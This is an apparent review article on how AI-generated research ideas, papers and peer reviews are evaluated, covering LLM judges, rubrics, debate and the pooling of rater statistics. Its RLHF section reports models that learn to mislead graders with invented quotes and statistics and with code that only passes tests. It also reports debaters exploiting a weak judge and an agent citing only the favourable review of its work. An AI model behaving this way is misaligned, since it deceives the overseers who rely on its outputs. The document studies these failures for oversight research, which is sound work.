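LLM judges could rate an idea many times cheaply, but their ratings have often differed from specialists'. In Bao and colleagues' study, none of the three LLM judges' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any quality. The judges gave most ideas similar scores in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores helped little.

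A correlation of 0.35 would look less poor if specialists also disagreed with each other, but nobody can check this directly because each author rated only ideas based on their own paper. As a benchmark, Bao and colleagues used 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time. They then trained a model on the authors' ratings, and it correctly predicted which of two biology ideas an author would find more novel 69% of the time. They conclude that the model exceeds the consistency of human reviewers. But the two percentages measure different things, because the reviewers were different people judging finished papers, while the model predicted one person's preferences between short hypotheses.

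LLM judges may also favour ideas written by other models. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had language models propose research questions based on the background to recent computer science papers. LLM judges rated these questions as highly novel and preferred them to the papers' own questions. Human experts preferred the papers' questions, and found many of the models' questions too narrow or too closely tied to a single source.

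The LLM judges preferred the model's questions partly because the scoring compared the best of five model questions with a single question from the authors. If a judge gave all six questions random scores without ties, the best of the five would win five times out of six. The authors' questions came from well-cited papers, and a language model reconstructed them using information about what each paper had achieved. The experts may therefore have preferred these questions because they had already proved fruitful, rather than because they were novel.

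LLM judges seem to do better when they and the human raters can consult the same earlier papers. In Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues' *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three PhD students rated 20 AI-generated ideas on NLP. The students and the LLM judges received the eight papers that the idea-writing model had read and five more from a web search. The correlation between the judges' and the students' average ratings was 0.68 for novelty compared with the eight papers, 0.50 for novelty compared with the wider literature, and 0.31 for quality. With only 20 ideas, these correlations are very uncertain, but the pattern fits Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, in which models compared two methods well but often failed to find the right paper.

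None of these studies asked non-experts to rate ideas. Lay readers had some success in predicting which psychology findings would replicate, but those findings were about everyday behaviour and came with plain-language descriptions. The scores that Si and colleagues' reviewers gave the proposals barely tracked the outcomes, so a non-expert might not do much worse at predicting the results of a prompting experiment. Novelty would probably be harder for a non-expert to judge, because even a reader who has the right earlier paper needs some mathematics to recognise that a "resonance graph" and a "weighted adjacency matrix" are the same thing.

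## AI-written papers and peer reviews judged by reviewers, editors and authors

A finished paper gives graders more evidence than a proposal because it includes experimental results. Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences that review human-written ones. Conferences and journals have also tried using AI systems as reviewers, so those reviews need grading too.

### One paper above a workshop's threshold

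The AI Scientist is a system that proposes machine-learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers, about a failed attempt to improve how neural networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 "accept". These scores put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold, but the other two papers did not reach it.

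The workshop welcomed negative results and accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at ICLR's main conference. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none met the main conference's standard. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives the example of one paper that credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 book author instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997. Lu and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as planned, before the organisers' final check. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

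People also chose which papers to send. At each stage they kept the most promising outputs, checking that the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that the system would have written the same three papers without this filtering, only at greater cost. But the reviewers' scores describe the selected papers, not the system's usual work. If one paper in ten were good enough, someone who generated 30 and could recognise the good ones would have three to submit. Even for selected papers, one success in three is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%.

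### Papers graded by researchers who had worked on the same question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used graders with deep expertise instead of conference reviewers. The researchers gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a conference of similar standing to ICLR. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power. The original papers' authors then graded its work as if reviewing for a top conference. One AI-written paper scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

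The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that the main personality traits in the experiments looked hand-picked and that one of the measures might be circular. The second was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. The agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on this problem, called the argument a "proof by example". He also named two earlier works that he thought already contained most of the paper's contribution.

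A general reviewer might have missed that overlap, or accepted a carefully documented negative result as an answer to the question. The original authors could also compare the agent's approach with their own, whereas conference reviewers see only the finished paper. They found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so the agent failed later, when it dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. Africa saw the hypotheses grow "narrower and less interesting."

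But most of the authors' objections did not require deep expertise. During the project, the agent gave a separate copy of the model only the finished paper to review. These reviews also included the objection to hand-picked traits and the point that six failed signals don't prove that none can work. They were more lenient than the authors' assessments, usually giving a "weak reject", and they mixed the worst flaws with many minor complaints. No human reviewers from outside the projects graded the papers, so the study can't show what they would have overlooked.

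The verdict also depended on which LLM judge was used. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, while two others were much more negative. The agent cited the favourable verdict in its final reports on both projects.

Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different way to answer the question. They also co-authored Kirgis and colleagues' study, whose core team says it is known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. These biases might have lowered a paper's score by a point or two. They are less likely to explain the rejections, since both papers exceeded the page limit and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for that alone.

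### How much depends on which reviewers read a paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how often two committees reach the same verdict on a paper. In 2021, its organisers sent 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling them. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If the same number of papers had been accepted at random, they would have disagreed about 35.1%, so kappa is roughly 0.35. These figures count as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after reading the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed about 26.6%. In 2014, they disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (25.9%).

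Because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, this much disagreement affects a large share of the accepted papers. In 2021, the two committees agreed on accepting only 99 papers, and about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Rejections were more consistent, with only 14.9% of the papers rejected by one committee accepted by the other. The committees agreed least on which papers to pick for special presentation. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

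Reviews at other conferences may be similarly noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise at ICLR from reviews between 2017 and 2025, without running papers through review twice. The paper's simulation with three reviewers per paper closely matched the disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021.

Acceptance at a more lenient venue depends less on luck but is also less impressive. If the workshop's reviewers were as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, a second set of reviewers would reject only about 20% of the papers that the first set accepted. The AI Scientist's success was therefore probably not just luck, but it shows only that the paper met a standard that most papers meet.

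Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can exploit the noise in a selective conference's decisions by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. A paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If ten AI-written papers each had that chance, the probability of at least one getting in would be 80%. To interpret an acceptance, readers need to know how many papers the developer generated and how many it submitted.

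Lu and colleagues also built an LLM judge, the Automated Reviewer, and compared its decisions with ICLR's. They report that it performs about as well as people, based partly on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of the conference's accepted papers that it accepts and the share of the conference's rejected papers that it rejects. The table compares the Automated Reviewer with one NeurIPS committee, treating that committee's decisions as predictions of the other committee's.

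| Measure | NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy but makes the opposite kind of mistake. Where ICLR accepts 32 of every 100 papers, it would accept about 62. It could still rank papers sensibly, which is what Lu and colleagues need to show that newer models write better ones. But because it is so lenient, its scores are weaker evidence that recent papers are approaching borderline quality for workshops.

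### Students reviewing for a major conference

Experience may matter less than care and training. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested this at ICML 2020, another leading machine-learning conference. First, 134 volunteers, mostly master's and junior PhD students with little or no reviewing experience, each reviewed one paper. The 52 who wrote the best reviews joined ICML's reviewers and could ask a senior researcher questions. Meta-reviewers, who each oversee about 20 submissions, rated the quality of the reviews.

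| Measure | Selected novices | ICML's other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of review, rated by meta-reviewers (1 to 3) | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Reviewer's own estimate of expertise (1 to 4) | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Average score given to papers (1 to 6) | 3.34 | 3.25 |
| Reviews updated after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the scores given to papers. The novices' reviews received higher ratings even though the novices considered themselves slightly less expert.

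This doesn't show that novices in general review better than experienced researchers. Stelmakh and colleagues tested the volunteers on the same task and chose the best 39%, while the other reviewers took no such test. Mentoring also fixed some early problems, such as reviews that discussed the authors instead of the paper. The novices were also near-experts by this report's standards, since they were studying machine learning or related subjects at leading universities.

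The meta-reviewers' ratings are not an independent check either. The meta-reviewers may have rewarded length, since the novices' reviews were two-thirds longer, and they did not rate whether the novices' verdicts on the papers were correct. Still, mentoring all 52 novices took only about half as much work as one meta-reviewer's job. For an evaluator who can't find enough experienced graders, testing less experienced ones on a sample task seems worth the effort.

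### AI reviews compared with paid human reviews

AI reviews are now good enough that editors sometimes prefer them to human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that reviews academics' drafts before they submit them to a journal. They collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers, written between 2019 and 2026. The reviewers were well paid and carefully chosen. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers and used GPT-5.5 as the LLM judge.

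The LLM judge preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors preferred it 87% of the time, but they judged only ten randomly selected pairs, according to Times Higher Education. If each editor judged ten pairs, 87% would match 26 of 30 verdicts. The editors' true rate of preferring the AI review could then be anywhere from about 70% to 95% if the verdicts were independent, and the uncertainty is greater if the editors all judged the same ten pairs.

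The LLM judge's perfect record is also hard to interpret. King and Worthington tried to rule out a preference for AI-style writing by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, but rewriting a review this way doesn't make it cover more points. RapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and constructive, and the judges used the same criteria, so a judge that rewarded coverage could choose the AI review every time. Rewarding coverage may be fair for a service that helps authors revise a draft, but a journal editor deciding whether to publish might prefer a short review that identifies one fatal flaw.

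In a blog post, *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the bioinformatician Heng Li argues that the editors couldn't judge the scientific depth of the reviews because they hadn't read the papers as closely as their authors or dedicated reviewers would. An editor can see that a review is specific, well organised and polite, but may not know whether its main criticism is right or whether it missed a more serious problem.

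King and Worthington's paper, which came out before Li's post, partly answers it. They checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims roughly a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources. This makes it less likely that the editors were persuaded by confidently stated errors. The answer is only partial because a review can make many correct points and still miss the most important one.

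Other comparisons of reviews have had mixed results. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. King and Worthington report that two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. They also cite a study of 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

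### Authors judging the reviews of their own papers

Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, invited 408 life scientists to compare an AI review of their paper with the human reviews they had already received. The 109 who rated the reviews found the human ones more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based. They rated the AI and human reviews about equally clear and polite.

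This comparison put the AI at a disadvantage because authors compared one AI review with the combined comments of human reviewers, usually three. Authors could also tell which review came from the AI because it had an unusual format, a tree of the paper's claims with the gaps in each one marked. Two of the three researchers had founded the company that makes the AI tool, and the third manages the service that provided the human reviews. Lemberger and colleagues treat the ratings as showing only broad trends.

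A much larger survey was more favourable to AI. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three, which were dwelling on minor issues (0.38), containing technical errors of their own (0.22) and making unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

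The overall averages may exaggerate the AI's advantage because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. For example, if authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 1, regardless of who wrote it, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35. The mix of raters can't explain the whole advantage, because Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found that the AI's advantage was larger among authors than among committee members.

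Self-selection is a bigger problem. Authors submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of those reviews. Authors who were impressed or annoyed may have been more likely to respond.

### Why the judges disagree

Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally say AI reviews are not better, but the results don't fit this pattern.

| Study | Judges | Knew which review was AI-written | Result |
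|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | LLM judge | No | AI review preferred in 100% of pairs |
| King and Worthington | Three former editors | No | AI review preferred 87% of the time |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Two editors | No | AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria |
| Biswas and colleagues | Authors and committee members | Yes | AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Authors | Yes | Human reviews higher on five of seven criteria |

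Authors reached opposite verdicts in the last two studies, so knowing the paper well doesn't by itself make someone prefer human reviews. The quality of the human reviews may explain part of the difference. AAAI had to recruit nearly three times as many committee members as the year before, and many of them were probably inexperienced. Its survey also asked about reviews one at a time, while authors in Lemberger and colleagues' study had comments from several reviewers from a specialised service. The two studies also covered different fields and used different AI systems.

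Someone who hasn't studied a paper would find it hard to spot what a review of it has missed. Nearly half of AAAI's committee members (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Almost as many (46.6%) said that the AI review had found problems that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

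Judges who have read the paper closely often have a stake in the verdict. In the 2021 NeurIPS survey, authors gave their own submissions a median 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26%. An author that confident may see a correct criticism as unfair. As with scientists rating ideas based on their own papers, it is hard to separate what authors know from what they want. Li concedes that authors may favour the review that asks for less work, although he thinks a long review that misses the main scientific problem is much worse.

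AAAI's AI reviews also didn't include a score or recommendation, so authors had less reason to blame them for a rejection. But authors of accepted papers also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, so resentment over rejection doesn't seem to fully explain the ratings.

Researchers who run these comparisons also have a stake in the results. Biswas and colleagues used their survey to assess their own reviewing system, and OpenAI donated the use of the model. King and Worthington's result, by contrast, threatens the human reviewing service that King's institute created, and King told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. This makes wishful thinking less likely, but the sample was only ten pairs.

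Planting errors in papers gives an independent check on whether a reviewer can find errors, which is only part of reviewing. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers, and their system caught more of them than a single language model with a simple prompt. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewer also found many of the right problems, but the agent responding to the review treated the most serious ones as no more important than the rest, and added caveats instead of starting again. An evaluator could test whether reviews give the most serious problem enough weight by asking the authors or another deep expert to pick that problem before seeing any reviews, then checking where each review ranked it.

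Judges may also rate AI reviews less favourably when the reviews create work for them. In an ordinary journal review, authors must answer every comment. The authors in Lemberger and colleagues' study had already finished that process, and according to Li, AAAI didn't require authors to answer the AI review point by point. Li describes seeing an AI review with more than 30 points and imagining the authors' despair at having to answer each one. He found no study of how AI reviews affect authors and papers when authors must answer every comment.

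## Non-experts helped by rubrics, critiques and debates

GPQA's non-experts had only a search engine, and they did little better than guessing. They might have done better if someone had supplied the expertise they lacked. An expert can write a rubric once for others to apply many times. An AI system can point out problems in an answer, or two AI systems can debate it in front of a non-expert. AI safety researchers call the problem of helping people grade work beyond their expertise *scalable oversight*, and they study it because they expect AI systems to eventually know more than any human who grades them.

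### Writing a rubric and applying it

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. The rubrics contain 8,316 items in total, each of which a replication passes or fails. The final score is an average that gives more weight to the more important parts of the paper.

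One rubric item requires that removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup tested. A non-expert can apply this without knowing what the term does. If the scores are 0.62, 0.55 and 0.71 with the term and 0.58, 0.49 and 0.73 without it, the replication fails the item because the third score rose from 0.71 to 0.73.

Another item requires code that creates two datasets "as described in Section 4.1" of the paper. The grader has to understand that section, read the code and decide whether any difference between them matters, even though the item looks just as specific. If the rubric listed the section's steps as separate items, the grader would still have to recognise each step in the code.

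Starace and colleagues wrote their rubrics for expert graders, splitting items until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Experts still needed tens of hours to grade one replication. The main experiment produced 360 replications, so they used an LLM judge, o3-mini, which cost about $66 per replication. They found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

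### How closely rubric graders agree with experts

Most studies of rubrics test LLM judges, and many report agreement as an *F1 score*. The F1 score for one mark, such as "met", is twice the number of items that both graders gave that mark, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. *Macro-F1* is the average of the scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, notes that this makes it less sensitive than raw agreement to one mark being much more common.

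Suppose a physician and an LLM judge each mark 70 of 100 items as met. They agree that 58 items are met and 18 are not. The F1 scores are 116/140 for "met" and 36/60 for "not met", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.71. The graders agree on 76% of the items, but their kappa is 0.43. A judge that marked everything as met would agree with the physician on 70% of items and have a macro-F1 of 0.41.

HealthBench, which uses GPT-4.1 to grade with physician-written rubrics, has real scores close to this example. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with 60,896 grades from physicians and found a macro-F1 of 0.709. A repeat of the check on a sample gave 0.707.

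| Rubric | LLM judge | Agreement with human graders (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | o3-mini | 0.83 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |
| ResearchRubrics, met or not met | Three models | 0.72–0.76 |
| ResearchRubrics, with partial credit | Three models | 0.53–0.57 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the rubrics cover different work and PaperBench averages its scores across papers. HealthBench's check also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and the judge may do better or worse on those.

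*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a set of 2,593 criteria for AI-written research reports, reports a lower score with partial credit and concludes that a third mark adds ambiguity. Some of the drop is expected, since random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common marks and about 0.33 with three. Even with two marks, the judges fell at least 12 to 17 percentage points short of the best agreement between people.

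People can agree closely when they use a detailed rubric. In *DRBench Pro*, pairs of annotators with PhD-level training marked 3,695 items for 12 reports and had a kappa of 0.841. Each report came from a different field, and with only ten annotators, many probably graded work outside their own. This is encouraging for non-experts, but it is evidence only of reliability, because nobody compared the annotators' marks with those of deep experts. None of these studies gave the rubrics to lay raters.

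Narrow rubric items seem to help people agree. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found that ratings on case-specific items were more reproducible than several broad ratings, such as how clearly a doctor explained something. But splitting a rubric into smaller items isn't always enough. In *DEER* (2025), five LLM judges graded expert-level reports, and finer items lowered both the correlation between their scores and experts' scores and the judges' agreement with each other (alpha 0.33, compared with 0.46 for the simplest method). When experts added guidance on what to look for in each report, alpha rose to 0.55 and the correlation with experts' scores was the highest of all the versions tested.

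The way a study measures agreement can make a judge look better than it is. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people with research experience read an LLM judge's scores and reasoning for 254 criteria and called them "reasonable" 97.5% of the time. They might have scored many of the criteria differently if they hadn't seen the judge's scores first, since seeing a judge's reasoning swayed Hwang and colleagues' raters.

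### Answers and errors the writer did not foresee

PaperBench based each rubric on a finished paper, which showed what a successful replication would look like. On an open question, a rubric writer has to guess what good answers will contain. Suppose a microbiologist writes ten items for the report on gut bacteria and sleep, including one for mentioning diet. One report covers all ten and then recommends that readers stop taking their sleeping pills. It gets full marks because no item mentions sleeping pills. Another report covers only eight but cites a new study in which the effect disappears once researchers control for diet. It scores 80%, although it may be the only report with the right answer.

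A rubric can also include errors to avoid. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, about 30% of the HealthBench criteria described content that an answer should not have. These criteria only catch errors that the physicians who wrote them thought of, so non-experts who apply the rubric perfectly will all miss the same errors.

The writer can also be wrong or out of date, which is why CLINB had senior scientists correct its rubrics.

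### From critiques to debates

A critique covers one answer, so it can point out errors that a rubric's writer didn't foresee. But a non-expert has to judge whether the critique is right. Someone can critique the critique, and a debate continues this process for several rounds.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates on questions about science fiction stories. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debate worked as follows:

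1. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story, and each received one answer to defend. The judge could not see the story.
2. Both models wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, quoting the story as evidence. A program marked each quote as verified if it matched the text exactly.
3. They wrote two more rounds of arguments, in which they could attack what the other had said earlier.
4. The judge read the transcript and gave a confidence level for each answer.

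In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, a single model argued for an assigned answer, and the judge could question the model. The assigned answer was wrong half the time.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges' 88% accuracy is close to the 89% that people scored in an earlier study when they could read the stories. The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. In debates where they could not ask questions, keeping only answers given with at least 75% confidence would have left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. They were wrong most often because the model defending the correct answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

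These judges lacked only the text, and the quote checker gave them reliable excerpts from it. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, the model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

### Judges who lack knowledge

A non-expert judging a scientific question may be unable to use the evidence even when every quote is real. Suppose one model quotes a paper saying that mice given a gut bacterium slept longer, and the other quotes the same paper saying that those mice ate a different diet. The judge has to know whether diet could have caused the difference in sleep. The models can explain this, but no program can verify their explanation.

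*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges, and compared tasks with and without a text hidden from the judge. Debate led to more accurate judgements than a single adviser on all nine tasks. But on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and a version of GPQA, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

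Kenton and colleagues warn that the single adviser is a weak baseline, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems usually argue for the answer they find most likely. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer, the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. If a real system is right 90% of the time, a judge like this would also be right about 90% of the time, but would not catch the errors in the other 10%. When one of two debaters chose its answer, the judge was much better at recognising the wrong choices.

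This may also explain an early positive result for a single assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and people without help. Kenton and colleagues say this setup resembled their version in which the adviser chooses its answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people, recruited online, who lacked knowledge of the subject. The questions covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. About half the participants in each condition started with a false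 belief about the topic.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and a single adviser doesn't. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and then decided alone, but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among people who had a single adviser.

The gain from debate is uncertain. If everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people, too few for its 57.6% accuracy after the debate to be significantly better than guessing. Its 9-point lead over the adviser group after the intervention is not significant either, with a standard error of about 7.6 points.

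Two other groups also read a debate and chose again before discussing it with people or language models. Based on the published percentages, the three groups together went from 157 to 190 correct answers out of 324, or from 48% to 59%. The final score is better than guessing but well below Khan and colleagues' 88%. Lack of knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30, while Carro and colleagues' participants each saw a single debate. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialist checked them.

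Other studies fit the pattern that debate helps less when the judge already has the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found smaller gains from debate in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. According to Carro and colleagues, debate improved accuracy less in that study than in theirs, but its participants were also more accurate before the debate.

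### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

All these forms of help depend on non-experts being able to use good evidence they are given. A more serious objection is that training models on human approval may teach them to produce evidence that only looks good. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings.

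*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects graders. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often both groups accepted wrong outputs.

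| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings from an earlier study | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, votes from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks themselves. On reading questions, they became better at inventing evidence. In one case, a trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotes and statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programs the models wrote became harder to read but passed all the tests evaluators wrote, even when the programs were wrong.

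Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval. They chose this reward because evaluators usually wrote roughly two simple tests themselves. When they rewarded models for correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often.

The time limits also matter, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The study is therefore good evidence about hurried graders, who are common, but it doesn't show how often graders who took their time would be misled. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

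No one seems to have published a direct replication. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern, in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% but also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. The paper didn't test whether people accepted more wrong answers.

The debate experiments suggest some possible remedies. Khan and colleagues' quote checker would have flagged the made-up quotes about open-access publishing, though not a real quote taken out of context, which an opposing debater might have pointed out. Khan and colleagues also found that selecting the most persuasive arguments from many attempts made LLM judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters.

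Selecting arguments is a weaker form of optimization than training a model to win. Carro and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, the models were less likely to exploit flaws in their training signal than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In the other, debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker language model that judged them.

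## Combining expert and non-expert ratings in one evaluation

Deep experts are too scarce to grade everything, so many evaluators have them grade part of the work and use cheaper raters for the rest. If an evaluator then averages all the grades, the worse system can rank first.

### How pooling reverses a ranking

Suppose experts give system A an average of 6 out of 10 and system B an average of 5. Lay raters are more generous and give them 8 and 7. Both groups put A one point ahead. But the experts had time for most of A's reports and few of B's, so they supplied 80% of A's ratings and only 20% of B's. The pooled averages are:

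$$A: \; 0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 8 = 6.4 \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 7 = 6.6$$

B wins even though both groups prefer A, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would only make the wrong result look more certain. The AAAI survey had a similar imbalance, since authors supplied a much larger share of the responses about human reviews than of those about AI reviews.

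To prevent this, experts should supply the same share of each system's ratings. If half of each system's ratings came from experts, A would score 7 and B would score 6. An evaluator who already has unbalanced ratings can average within each rater type, then combine the two averages using the same weights for both systems. With equal weights for experts and non-experts, this also produces 7 and 6.

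Both systems should answer the same questions, too. Otherwise, one system may score lower because it got harder questions, which looks the same as lower quality. Sharing questions also usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, and their scores on the same question correlate at 0.5 because hard questions lower both. With 100 shared questions, the standard error of the difference between the systems is 0.16. With 100 different questions for each system, it is 0.23. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that shared inputs were generally more efficient on six machine translation datasets, although in theory the opposite can happen.

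Giving both systems the same mix of expert and lay ratings doesn't help when the groups disagree about which system is better. Suppose experts give A 6 and B 5, while lay raters give A 7 and B 9. With half the ratings from each group, B wins by 7 to 6.5. With 80% from experts, A wins by 6.2 to 5.8. The winner depends on the share of expert ratings the evaluator could afford. The evaluator should report the two groups' results separately and say which qualities each group could judge.

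Pairwise preferences remove differences in how generously raters score, because each rater compares both outputs. But if experts and lay raters prefer different systems, an Elo score fitted to their combined votes still depends on the share of votes from each group.

### How much averaging can remove

An evaluator who can't afford many experts might use a large group of lay raters instead. Whether the group does as well as one expert depends on how many of their errors the lay raters share.

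Let *r* be the correlation between one rater's scores and true quality, and let *p* be the correlation between two raters' scores. Scale the quality and every rater's scores to have a variance of 1. The average of *n* raters' scores then still has a covariance of *r* with quality, but its variance shrinks to *p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*, because the raters' unrelated errors partly cancel. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the average's correlation with quality:

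$$r_n = \frac{r}{\sqrt{p + (1-p)/n}}$$

As *n* grows, the correlation approaches *r*/√*p*, and no number of raters can push it higher.

| One rater's correlation with quality (*r*) | Correlation between raters (*p*) | 5 raters | 20 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

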